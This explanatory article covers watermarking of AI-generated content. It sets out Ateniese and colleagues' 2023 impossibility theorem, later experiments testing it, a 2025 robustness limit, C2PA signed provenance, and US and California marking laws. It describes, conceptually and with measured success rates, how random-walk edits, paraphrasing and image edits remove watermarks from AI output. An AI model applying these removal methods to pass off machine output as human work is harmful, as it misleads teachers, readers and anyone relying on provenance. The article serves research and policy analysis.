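# Giuseppe Ateniese's watermarking results and the rules that rely on marking AI content

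## The 2023 proof that strong watermarks can be removed

Giuseppe Ateniese is a cryptographer, a professor of computer science and an Eminent Scholar in cybersecurity at George Mason University in Virginia. According to his George Mason staff page, *Giuseppe Ateniese*, he earlier chaired the computer science department at the Stevens Institute of Technology and helped found the Information Security Institute at Johns Hopkins University.

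In late 2023, Ateniese and five co-authors published *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023), which proved that, under stated assumptions, no AI watermark can withstand every efficient attempt to remove it. A watermark here is a hidden statistical signal placed in a model's output so that a detector can later recognise it.

The result came out just as governments were turning to watermarks. Models had become good enough that people could pass off their output as human work, and Zhang and colleagues list misinformation, automated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and cheating on schoolwork as the resulting worries. A machine-readable mark offered a way to tell AI content from human work at scale. The White House took up the idea in 2023, and the European Union later required marking in its AI Act.

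### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. This randomness makes it possible to add a watermark. In the KGW scheme, the generator uses a secret key to pick a new "green" half of the vocabulary before each token, then slightly raises the odds of the green tokens. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the green halves and count how many of the text's tokens fall in them.

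The detector converts this count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected by chance. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, z = 2(G − T/2)/√T. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 will be green. A count of 129 gives a z-score just above 4, the level at which the KGW detector flags a text.

A person could also write 129 green tokens by luck. The false positive rate is the probability that the detector flags content that did not come from the watermarked model. Because the key is random, designers can bound this rate without knowing anything about how people write. Ordinary "AI detectors", which look for machine-like features in unmarked text, have no such bound. The rate has to be low because at 5 percent, a professor who checks 1,000 honest essays will wrongly accuse about 50 students.

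The 2023 theorem covers both secret-key schemes, in which only holders of the key can run the detector, and public schemes, in which anyone can. A secret key makes removal harder because the attacker cannot check whether it has worked.

A mark that nobody can find by accident may still be easy to remove. For example, a provider could append the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model" to every answer, and anyone could delete it. The 2023 theorem concerns only strong watermarks, defined as those that no computationally bounded attacker can remove without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. Weak watermarks exist and are useful for tasks such as keeping AI text out of the training data of later models. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025),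 by Ateniese, Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues, quantifies how much damage a mark can survive.

### The theorem

Most earlier attempts to remove watermarks reworded a text while keeping its meaning. Zhang and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only an equally good answer, which may be a different one. A student who asks a model for an essay, for example, can use any other essay that would earn the same grade. Rewording can leave part of a watermark in place because the content can carry the signal as well as the wording. If a prompt leaves the characters' names in a story open, the names in the output can carry part of the signal, and a rewording that keeps them keeps that part too.

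A quality function Q(x, y) therefore scores how well the answer y responds to the prompt x, from 0 to 1. An attack on y succeeds if it produces an answer y′ that the detector does not flag and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

The theorem assumes the attacker has two abilities, each called an oracle, the term in theoretical computer science for a black box that is assumed to work. The quality oracle is the ability to judge how well an output answers the prompt. The authors defend this assumption with a rule of thumb, which they don't formally prove, that checking work is easier than producing it. By this rule, a model that can write a good essay should be able to grade one, so the attacker could even ask the watermarked model itself.

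The perturbation oracle is the ability to make small random changes that often preserve quality. "Often" here means only that the probability of preserving quality stays above some fixed number greater than zero, which is enough because the attacker can discard the bad changes.

The proof also requires a condition on where the changes lead, and this has turned out to be the contested part. The good answers to a prompt can be drawn as points in a graph, with an arrow from one point to another wherever a single change can turn the first answer into the second. The graph must be irreducible, meaning that the attacker can get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. It must also be aperiodic, meaning that the number of changes needed to return to an answer is not always a multiple of some fixed number greater than one.

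Some prompts fail this condition. For example, a set of linear equations with a prescribed format for the solution has only one right answer, so any change makes it worse. But the authors point out that such prompts also leave the model no room to add a watermark, because a watermark needs many good answers from which the key selects a small fraction.

Given these assumptions, an attacker can remove the watermark by a random walk among good answers. The attacker starts with the watermarked answer and tries random changes, keeping each one only if the result is at least as good as the original answer. By a standard theorem about such walks, the probability of being at any particular point approaches a fixed value, whatever the starting point. Similarly, after a pack of cards has been shuffled enough times, a player can't use its original order to predict the next card. The mixing time is the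 number of random steps after which the result hardly depends on the starting point.

The secret key affected only where the walk began, not the changes or the grades that steer it. So once the end point no longer depends on the start, it no longer depends on the key. The detector then flags the final answer as it would a text by someone who never used the model, with a probability of at most about the false positive rate. This bound holds for every fixed text when the key is random, which is why the argument covers all schemes at once and the attacker does not need to know which one is in use.

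The paper gives an example with a false positive rate of 1/10 and changes that preserve quality half the time. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of about (1 − 0.1)/2 = 9/20. The division by two arises because the simple version of the theorem assumes that good answers are connected by such changes, but only for answers at or above the median quality of watermarked outputs. About half of all watermarked answers start below the median, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those. Changes that fail to preserve quality do not affect this factor and only raise the number of attempts to about two for each step of the walk.

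A stronger assumption reduces the loss. If the good answers are connected from the tenth percentile of quality upwards, success rises to about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it approaches 9/10 as that percentile falls towards zero. It can't go higher because the detector may flag even an unrelated text one time in ten. With a false positive rate of 1/100, the limit rises to 99/100, so a detector that is safe to use on students allows the attacker a higher success rate.

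What the theorem does not show is that the walk is short. The number of changes to try grows with the mixing time, and Zhang and colleagues assume good mixing without proving it for any real model. The bound they quote for the mixing time is proportional to

1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π_min · ε)),

where π_min is the probability of the least likely answer once the walk has settled, ε is the remaining dependence on the start that one is willing to tolerate, and g, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly that dependence fades (technically, g is the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix in absolute value). The sheer number of possible texts is less of an obstacle than it looks, since it enters through a logarithm. For 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, with all texts equally likely, the logarithm of the number of texts is only about 2,000. The trouble lies in g. If the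 good answers form clusters with few bridges between them, g is close to 1 and the bound can become astronomically large.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) proves that a random walk longer than the mixing time defeats a family of code watermarks, and estimates that the walk takes less computation than generating the code in most cases. Code is probably a favourable case for this attack, because programmers have a stock of rewriting rules that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and nobody has such a list for essays.

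Zhang and colleagues also expect more capable models to improve attacks more than they improve watermarks. They again give no formal proof, but offer a thought experiment as intuition. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one in N meets. A model that can satisfy the condition has only one answer left to give, so it cannot embed a watermark by choosing among answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models of November 2023 were far from able to do this.

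### The experiments of 2023

The authors also tested the walk on real systems. The tests are now dated, since the models were small even for 2023. For text, they had Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, continue news articles. They attacked three watermarking schemes: KGW; Unigram, a relative of KGW designed to survive a bounded number of edits; and EXP, which doesn't distort the model's choice of words when averaged over all keys. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, then compared each altered text with its original.

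| Scheme | z-score before | z-score after | GPT-4 quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.236 | 1.628 | −0.0877 |
| Unigram | 8.210 | 1.456 | −0.0812 |
| EXP | 3.540 | 0.745 | −0.0675 |

A detector that flags text with a z-score above 1.645 has a false positive rate of 5 percent, and even with a threshold that low, it would miss the average text after the attack. For KGW and a text of 200 tokens, the drop in z-score is equivalent to going from about 144 green tokens to about 112, where 100 would be expected by chance.

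The quality score counts +1 when GPT-4 strongly preferred the altered text, −1 when it strongly preferred the original and 0 otherwise. A score of −0.0877 therefore means that, per hundred comparisons, GPT-4 strongly preferred the original about nine more times than it strongly preferred the altered text. That is a small loss of quality, but the score doesn't capture mild damage because slight preferences count as 0.

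Two features of the set-up make the attack look more effective in these figures. An attack could stop as soon as the z-score fell below 1.645, which assumes the attacker roughly knows the detector's threshold, and the quality scores cover only successful attacks. However, a control test indicates that the quality check had a real effect. The weaker model that supplied the changes also wrote 40 texts unaided, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time.

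Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two image watermarks. The average p-value, which is the probability of seeing so strong a signal in an unmarked image, rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from about 0.00002 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark. The quality scores were −0.088 and −0.138, respectively. They call the image results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the models under attack. This matters because anyone who has an unmarked model of equal ability can use it to generate new content instead of removing a watermark.

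### The 2025 challenge

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), by seven researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the most thorough test of the theorem's assumptions. The team had Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the one in the 2023 tests, write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles from prompts that ranged from very open to very specific. They watermarked the texts with KGW and two newer schemes, SIR and Adaptive, which take the meaning of the text into account. They then ran random walks with seven kinds of change, from swapping single words to rewriting the whole document.

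Nobody can compute g for a graph of this size, so the team measured mixing indirectly. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only guess. In 4,555 tests, on walks of 100 to 1,000 steps, Llama-3.1-70B identified the correct starting text 98.84 percent of the time, and two stronger models identified it in the remaining 53 tests. Llama-3.1-70B failed 13 of 54 harder tests, which used 500 rewritten sentences and starting texts that closely resembled each other, but the strongest of the three models was correct in every case.

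This is good evidence that the walks stopped far short of the mixing time, but weaker evidence that the watermarks survived. Making a text independent of the starting text erases its watermark, but an attacker can also erase it with smaller changes. An essay can lose its green tokens and still be traceable because it keeps the original's argument and examples. By the paper's own removal figures, some watermarks disappeared although every origin remained traceable.

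To test automatic judges for the quality oracle, the team collected 795 human comparisons between altered texts and their originals and checked how well the judges agreed with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4 percent (F1 combines the share of a judge's verdicts that are right with the share of cases it catches). Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that errors add up. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right in 70.9 percent of its approvals has a more than 96 percent chance of approving at least one degraded text in ten steps. But one bad approval need not spoil the final text, so the human review of the final texts is the better measure.

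Averaged over all schemes and kinds of change, the walks removed the watermark 26.1 percent of the time. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 of the successful results for each combination of scheme and change with the originals. After the team discounted the texts that had become worse, the average fell to 10.5 percent.

The averages somewhat overstate the watermarks' strength because they include word-swapping methods that hardly ever worked, and a real attacker would choose the method that works best. After human review, the best method succeeded in 18.1 percent of cases against Adaptive, and in 22.7 and 48.6 percent against the other two schemes. The paper's main table and appendix appear inconsistent about which of those two is KGW and which is SIR. The samples are also small. Even so, an attacker who must not be caught could not rely on a method that works 48.6 percent of the time,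 although that rate is still high against a watermark that is supposed to be strong.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect all the good answers to a prompt. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. A walk from one to the other has to pass through blends of the two, and most of those would be muddled, so the good answers may form separate groups. The researchers argue this without measuring it, and they concede that larger changes or brief dips in quality might connect the groups.

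None of this refutes the theorem, under which an attacker can remove the watermark if they have both oracles and the walk mixes. Those conditions were not met in the Los Angeles experiments, where the walk did not mix and the judging was unreliable. The experiments used texts by Llama-3.1-70B, editing tools and automatic judges from 2024 and early 2025, and at most 1,000 steps. An attacker of that period could not count on the 9/20 of the worked example. The theorem still rules out a proof that some watermark is strong in every setting, including those where the assumptions hold.

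Attackers have other methods, so a watermark is not safe just because a random walk is weak against it. In the tests in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025), paraphrasing left watermark detection close to random. In *Fragile by Design*, Falahati and Golab prove a separate impossibility result, that no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible against an idealised paraphraser. The removal method in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (May 2026) beat a random walk on four of five schemes and held detection below 43 percent on all five, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

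Zhang and colleagues do not seem to have replied in print to the Los Angeles paper, and nobody seems to have repeated its mixing and judging tests with 2026 models. Better models could well change the judging results. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that language models are worse at checking text than writing it, because their training rewards fluent continuation and rarely includes drafts with corrections. But they list cheap reasoning models among the advances that could make automatic judges accurate enough to sustain an attack.

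## The authors' advice to policymakers and their 2025 follow-up

At the end of their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues say they hope policymakers will take the findings into account and form realistic expectations of watermarks. They neither endorse nor criticise any law.

The authors' main warning is that a watermark will not stop a determined attacker. They also expect better models to favour attackers, and Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) give a further reason for this in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the paper. A model that judges an altered text only needs to answer with yes, no or a single number, which is too short to carry a watermark. But a better judge would not by itself make the random walk mix.

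Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks. One is filtering training data, where nobody is trying to hide anything and the mark mostly has to survive copying. Others are tracing exact copies of a text or picture, and making it more costly or inconvenient to cheat or produce misinformation. For example, a weak watermark can catch a student who pastes in a model's answer unchanged. Edelman and colleagues are more guarded and write that most settings with a real adversary need a strong watermark. In a December 2023 talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak nonetheless repeated that weak watermarks have several applications.

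The paper's last piece of advice is to look at where content came from. Zhang and colleagues argue that in many cases of disinformation the source matters more than whether AI made the content, and that cryptography can help establish the source. A real photograph of an old flood misleads people when it is posted as today's news, and a ministry's press release is not false just because a model drafted it. The advice is less useful for schoolwork, since a teacher already knows who handed in the essay and wants to know who wrote it.

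Ateniese did not co-write the blog post that calls for future regulations to rest on "realistic assessments" of watermarking, though readers could easily attribute that call to him. His bluntest statement seems to be the summary of a talk he gave at Sapienza University of Rome in May 2025, *The Illusion of Reliable Attribution in Generative AI*. It describes watermarking as "no dependable safeguard" and recommends "more cautious and realistic approaches to digital provenance". The summary goes further than the theorem because it states that watermarks can always be removed, without including the theorem's assumptions.

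Ateniese does not appear to have commented publicly on any particular law. The 2025 paper he co-wrote cites the White House's Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act, but only in its introduction, where Francati and colleagues call watermarking one of the most promising ways to tell AI content from human work.

### The 2025 threshold

The 2023 theorem leaves open how much damage a watermark can take before it fails. Francati and colleagues answer this for watermarks that work like error-correcting codes, which people use to send messages over noisy lines. The generator hides a secret string of symbols, called a codeword, in its output, and the detector looks for what is left of it.

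No scheme of this kind can both keep a low false positive rate and guarantee to survive independent corruption of more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of its symbols, where q is the size of the alphabet. Corruption is independent if the attacker changes each symbol without regard to the others. The limit is half for bits (q = 2) and three quarters for four symbols.

Suppose an attacker replaces every bit of the codeword with the result of a coin toss. About half of the tosses will match the old bit, so only about half of the bits change. Yet the new string is completely random and holds no trace of the codeword or the key. To survive this much damage, a detector would have to flag the new string. But it would then also flag random strings that never had a watermark, because they look exactly the same, so it could not have a low false positive rate. With four symbols instead of two, a random draw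 matches the old symbol one time in four, so the same attack changes about three quarters of the symbols.

The number of changes varies a little around its average, so the theorem includes a small margin δ. The probability that the attacker changes more than a fraction (1 − 1/q)(1 + δ) of n symbols is at most

exp(−δ²n(1 − 1/q)/3).

For 16,384 bits and a margin of 5 percent, this comes to about 0.001. The attacker therefore almost always stays below 52.5 percent.

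Tolerating more false alarms helps very little. A detector that flags unrelated strings with probability at most c can't flag scrambled codewords more often than that, so it misses at least about 1 − c of them. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it misses at least about 99 percent. Even a detector that flagged half of all unrelated strings would miss about half of the scrambled codewords.

Francati and colleagues also show that some scheme works at every damage rate below the limit. Their example uses a random secret key as the codeword and flags any string that differs from the key in few enough places. With 16,384 bits, the cut-off could be 7,782 differences, or 47.5 percent. An unrelated string will differ in about 8,192 places, with a standard deviation of 64, so it will almost never fall within the cut-off. A longer codeword allows a cut-off closer to half. The example is not a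 practical watermark, but Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had already designed one in 2024 that withstands independent changes to almost half of its bits. The new theorem implies that nobody can improve on that rate.

The proof needs no quality oracle, perturbation oracle or mixing, so the Los Angeles objections to the 2023 theorem don't apply to it. But it covers a much narrower kind of damage and ignores quality. For example, an attacker who replaced every word of an essay at random would destroy the watermark but also make the essay unreadable.

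The limit also depends heavily on what counts as a symbol. If each token of a text is one symbol and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the limit is 99.997 percent, so the theorem rules out only watermarks that would survive the replacement of practically every token. The theorem matters most for schemes that store their mark in bits.

Even for bits, the limit concerns what a scheme can guarantee. An edit that flipped every bit would leave an inverted copy of the codeword, which a detector could easily recognise. Whether an edit destroys a watermark in practice therefore has to be tested.

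### The image test

Francati and colleagues ran such a test on an image watermark that Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song published in 2025. The scheme hides its codeword in the plus and minus signs of 16,384 numbers that the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. To check a picture, the software estimates those numbers from the pixels. It gets about one sign in ten wrong even if the picture is unedited, and a decoder then tries to correct the errors.

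Most routine edits did too little damage to remove the watermark. Noise, blur and colour changes flipped at most 26 percent of the signs. Compression heavy enough to visibly spoil the picture flipped 32 to 34 percent, and the watermark was still detectable. But one routine edit, which left the picture looking almost the same, flipped about half of the signs. In more than 1,000 cases, the decoder never recovered the codeword.

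The result is striking for such a mild edit, but it concerns a single scheme. Francati and colleagues acknowledge that the edit is not the independent noise assumed in the theorem. It changes the whole image systematically, so a detector that first tried to undo the edit might recover the mark, but they did not test this.

The decoder's failure also differs somewhat from the failure the theorem describes. In the example for which Francati and colleagues give exact figures, the edit flipped 48.07 percent of the signs. If the flips were independent, this would be nearly five standard deviations below half, and someone who already knew the codeword could still recognise it. The decoder has to work out the codeword, which is harder. Gunn, Zhao and Song's scheme also has a separate detector that only tests whether a mark is present, and Francati and colleagues call the decoder less reliable than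 this detector. They write that detection failed completely too, but they report figures only for flipped signs and decoding.

Based on this test, they argue that removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content, whereas a single edit can remove one from an image without visibly harming it. Image watermarks therefore seem more fragile than text watermarks.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite view. They concentrate on images, audio and video because checks on these are more reliable. Citing the 2023 paper, they warn that every text watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing and works poorly on short texts. The two views are compatible because Francati and colleagues study how much an attacker must damage the content to remove a mark, while Microsoft's team studies how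 often a check gives the right answer in practice. One scheme is also too little evidence for a general ranking.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Young and colleagues at Microsoft expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove even the best hidden marks. California's AI Transparency Act requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, and the Microsoft team judges that such marks are not feasible.

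### Verifying the source

The best-known way to follow the advice to check sources is to use signed metadata, which is provenance information attached to a file and protected by a digital signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for it and calls the records Content Credentials. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition.

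A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the C2PA standard creates a record of where a file came from, what edits were made and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content is altered, and then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the record and that the record still matches the content.

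A digital signature is a different kind of evidence from a watermark. Nobody can feasibly forge a secure signature without the key, and no equivalent of a random walk can gradually produce one. A news agency can therefore prove that a video is its own by signing it.

A signature can't prove that the video is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the metadata since signing and links it to a particular key, but the signer may have signed a false statement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

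C2PA's standard has also had security problems in practice. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) summarised what they describe as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of the standard. They could replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection. They could also give a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro a false location, because the signature did not cover the location data.

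Golaszewski and colleagues give the example of a Nikon camera that a photographer had used to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made its signatures invalid. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it. They advise policymakers to treat C2PA as an emerging technology and not yet to rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

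These are mostly engineering faults, and they are fixable. Golaszewski and colleagues have no complaint about the underlying cryptography. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of its specifications in January 2026, but none of the others in version 2.4 that April.

The metadata is also easy to lose, which is a harder problem. It is usually stored in the file but is not part of the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it, and converting the file to another format can remove it. Anyone who wants to hide a file's origin can delete the metadata before posting it. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata works only in formats that have room for it, such as PDF files and Office documents. Most text therefore has no metadata to begin with, and a paragraph copied out of a PDF loses its signature.

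To solve this, C2PA stores a copy of the record elsewhere and puts a watermark in the content that leads back to it. Young and colleagues recommend this combination. Even a weak watermark is suitable here, because it has to survive uploads and format changes more often than deliberate attacks. The combination also helps when the metadata and the watermark disagree, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats as a concrete reason to investigate. But someone who removes both leaves a file with no sign of its origin, and Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as states, to be able to do this.

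A missing signature therefore proves nothing, because the file may come from a camera that doesn't support the standard, it may have lost its record in an upload, or someone may have deleted the record to deceive. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and advises against drawing any conclusion from their absence alone.

That could change if nearly everything had credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that checkers can deter people from stripping metadata only by treating its absence as suspicious, so authentic content needs it too. Suppose one in 20 genuine photographs reaches viewers with its credentials intact, and no fake has any. Fakes are then only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as likely as genuine photographs to lack credentials. If 19 in 20 genuine photographs kept their credentials, fakes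 would be 20 times as likely to lack them. Missing credentials would then be real evidence of a fake, but they would also cast suspicion on honest photographers with older cameras.

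## The White House commitments and the 2023 executive order

The two best-known US policies on watermarking came before the 2023 theorem, so it could not have informed them. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Zhang and colleagues released the first version of their paper eight days later, on 7 November.

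### The companies' commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SecurityWeek reported that they had promised "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarks, so that people could recognise AI output. That phrase comes from the White House's announcement and seems to cover every kind of content. DW's *AI*, a news report on the announcement, lists text among the content that the companies would mark.

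The fifth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers only audio and visual content. It calls for "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", so a company could comply by using signed metadata without a watermark. It applies only to publicly available systems that are more powerful than those of July 2023 and that a company introduced after developing its marking system. It sets no deadline for developing that system. It also exempts content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The companies also agreed to develop tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their systems.

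The document doesn't define "robust". If the word meant that no attacker could remove the mark, the companies promised something the 2023 theorem rules out under its assumptions. A mark that only had to survive cropping and compression would be a weak watermark, which is achievable. Without a list of edits the mark has to survive, nobody could test whether a company had kept its commitment.

The commitments were also unenforceable, as they included no penalties and no regulator. The companies intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, welcomed the agreement but told DW that many technology companies had failed to act on such pledges before.

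A joint pledge reduces the competitive pressure on AI companies not to watermark. *Bravo to AI companies that agreed to voluntary commitments* points out that a business using a language model to write marketing copy may not want readers to know. A provider that watermarks its output could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. However, this example involves text, which the pledge left out.

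*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of policy on marking AI content, reports that OpenAI developed a text watermark for ChatGPT but did not deploy it. OpenAI's stated concerns included false positives, stigma for people who use ChatGPT because they are not native speakers, and how easily people could remove the mark. In a survey, about 30 percent of users said that watermarks would discourage them from using ChatGPT. The decision did not break OpenAI's earlier White House commitment, which covered only audio and visual content.

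There is little evidence on how well the companies kept the pledge. To the knowledge of Fábrega and colleagues, only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed hidden watermarks by September 2025, more than two years after the pledge. The other four signatories may still have complied, because metadata also counted and a company that offered only text models had nothing to mark. Amazon made its detector public, but Google and Meta did not. Keeping detectors private falls short of the pledge's aim of informing users, although the wording doesn't explicitly require the tools to be public.

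### Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined watermarking as embedding in AI outputs information that is "typically difficult to remove". Unlike the companies' pledge, the definition covered text.

The word "typically" allows exceptions, so the theorem doesn't contradict the definition. But the difficulty of removal depends on the scheme and on who is trying. In the Los Angeles tests of 2025, random walks removed some text watermarks much more often than others, while someone who merely copied the text would have removed none of them.

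The order's section on synthetic content had two aims, one of which was to identify and label content made by AI. The theorem bears directly on this aim, because the mark has to survive even if people try to remove it.

The other aim was to establish the authenticity of content that the federal government produces, where the threat is forgery. Stripping the signature from a genuine press release gives readers less reason to trust it. To pass off a fake as official, an attacker would have to add a valid signature, which the theorem does not cover.

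An agency has to choose a method that is hard to forge. Fábrega and colleagues warn that most ways of marking AI content can be forged because an attacker with enough marked examples can learn to put the mark on other content. Digital signatures do not have this weakness. An agency can also sign everything it publishes, which makes a missing signature more suspicious than it would be on an ordinary photograph.

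The order gave these tasks to government offices:

| Office | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Report on methods for tracking provenance and for labelling and detecting AI content | 240 days from the order |
| Commerce Department | Develop guidance on existing tools and practices | 180 days from the report |
| Office of Management and Budget | Tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content | 180 days from the guidance |
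| Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | Consider changing the rules for government purchases | No deadline |

None of this required companies to watermark anything. Another part of the order, however, directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests.

The main result of the work on synthetic content was *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a report by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the report, numbered NIST AI 100-4, on 20 November 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*.

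NIST was less confident about watermarks than the order's definition implied. Fábrega and colleagues recount that it listed drawbacks for each of five hidden watermarking techniques. NIST judged that one technique, which changes pixels or words in a predictable way, had limited robustness and security, because compression, cropping or even "simple find/replace" can remove the mark. It also warned that malicious actors often use freely available models or build their own from open-source code, and can easily remove the safeguards. Their output has no watermark, so they don't need the theorem's random walk to remove one.

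President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The guidance on authenticating government content, the part of the plan that the theorem does not affect, would have been due in June 2025 if each office had used all its allotted time.

NIST's report remained available as non-binding guidance. The companies' commitments were separate from the order, so its revocation did not formally end them. Fábrega and colleagues note that a later executive order on AI contained no watermarking mandate.

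### Policy language and technical limits

NIST's caution was unusual among the documents that Fábrega and colleagues examined. The team, including the watermark designer Miranda Christ, collected 49 documents from January 2022 to the start of January 2025. Thirty-six were failed bills, seven were enacted laws and six were other policy documents, including Executive Order 14110 and the NIST report. Most came from the United States and a few from the EU.

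Two researchers labelled what each document covered, developing the categories as they read. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Only ten of the 43 bills and laws mentioned robustness, and none mentioned any other technical property. All ten described robustness in general terms, without naming the edits that a mark must survive. Fourteen required some form of hidden mark, but only two of those mentioned how anyone would detect it, so the other twelve, read literally, would accept a watermark that nobody can find.

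Some requirements were impossible to meet. Every bill that made AI providers responsible for marking required them to mark all covered output, but the answers to some prompts, such as a request for a single vowel, have almost no room for a hidden signal.

Seven bills also prohibited removing marks. Fábrega and colleagues warn that these bans could make it illegal to compress an image or to study how watermarks fail. Only one of the seven, from Ohio, limited the ban to people who intended to conceal that AI had made the content. Such laws could make removal experiments like those in the 2023 paper legally risky, although policymakers need those experiments to find out what a watermark can survive.

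The study is good evidence that the wording is vague, but weaker evidence that lawmakers misunderstood the technology. Lawmakers may have left out details on purpose to keep the law from becoming outdated. Fábrega and colleagues themselves suggest that laws could name the relevant properties and let standards bodies work out the specifics.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California has made marking compulsory through its AI Transparency Act, which passed in 2024 as SB 942 and was one of the seven enacted laws in the study. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that a second law, AB 853, moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The state then rewrote the Act through SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*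 (2026).

The Act requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. This requirement does not cover text. The disclosure must include a unique identifier, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and whether the system created or altered the content. A hidden watermark can hold only limited data, but the Act allows the disclosure to link to a website with the details.

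SB 1000 extended these duties from systems with more than a million monthly users to every generative AI system publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking content. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation.

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the original Act required the hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) adds "or tamper with" and moves the feasibility qualifier to the front, where it applies to the whole disclosure.

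If the theorem's assumptions hold for images, video and audio, no watermark in them can be permanent. A watermark could still be "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, since the theorem doesn't show that the attack is quick or needs little computing power. But that difficulty may not last, because once a skilled person has turned an attack into an app, anyone who downloads it can remove the same kind of mark with little effort.

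What the Act requires therefore depends largely on the words "technically feasible". Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* judges that marks as strong as the Act describes are not feasible, so a provider might argue that it has no duty to include one. That reading would defeat the Act's purpose, and a court would probably require the best mark that current technology allows, which would be a weak watermark under the theorem's assumptions.

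The best weak watermark is also hard to identify. Fábrega and colleagues point out that one image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse, and neither is clearly stronger. Robustness also conflicts with quality, since the most robust visible mark would cover the entire picture. A mark that complies one year may not comply the next as technology improves.

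The findings at the start of SB 1000 suggest a more workable test. They refer to making provenance information "resilient to common transformations", again as far as technically feasible. The law lists several common edits, including cropping, resizing, colour changes and file conversion, but only to define minor modifications, for which providers need not add a disclosure. Regulators could test whether marks survive those edits, though the Act does not require this.

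California's lawmakers knew about these limits before they passed SB 1000. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Becker, acknowledges that some methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attacks or even file compression. The committee's staff add that screenshots and common editing programs can strip watermarks relatively easily. They also describe the opposite problem, in which someone runs a genuine photograph through an AI system and gets it back almost unchanged but with an AI watermark.

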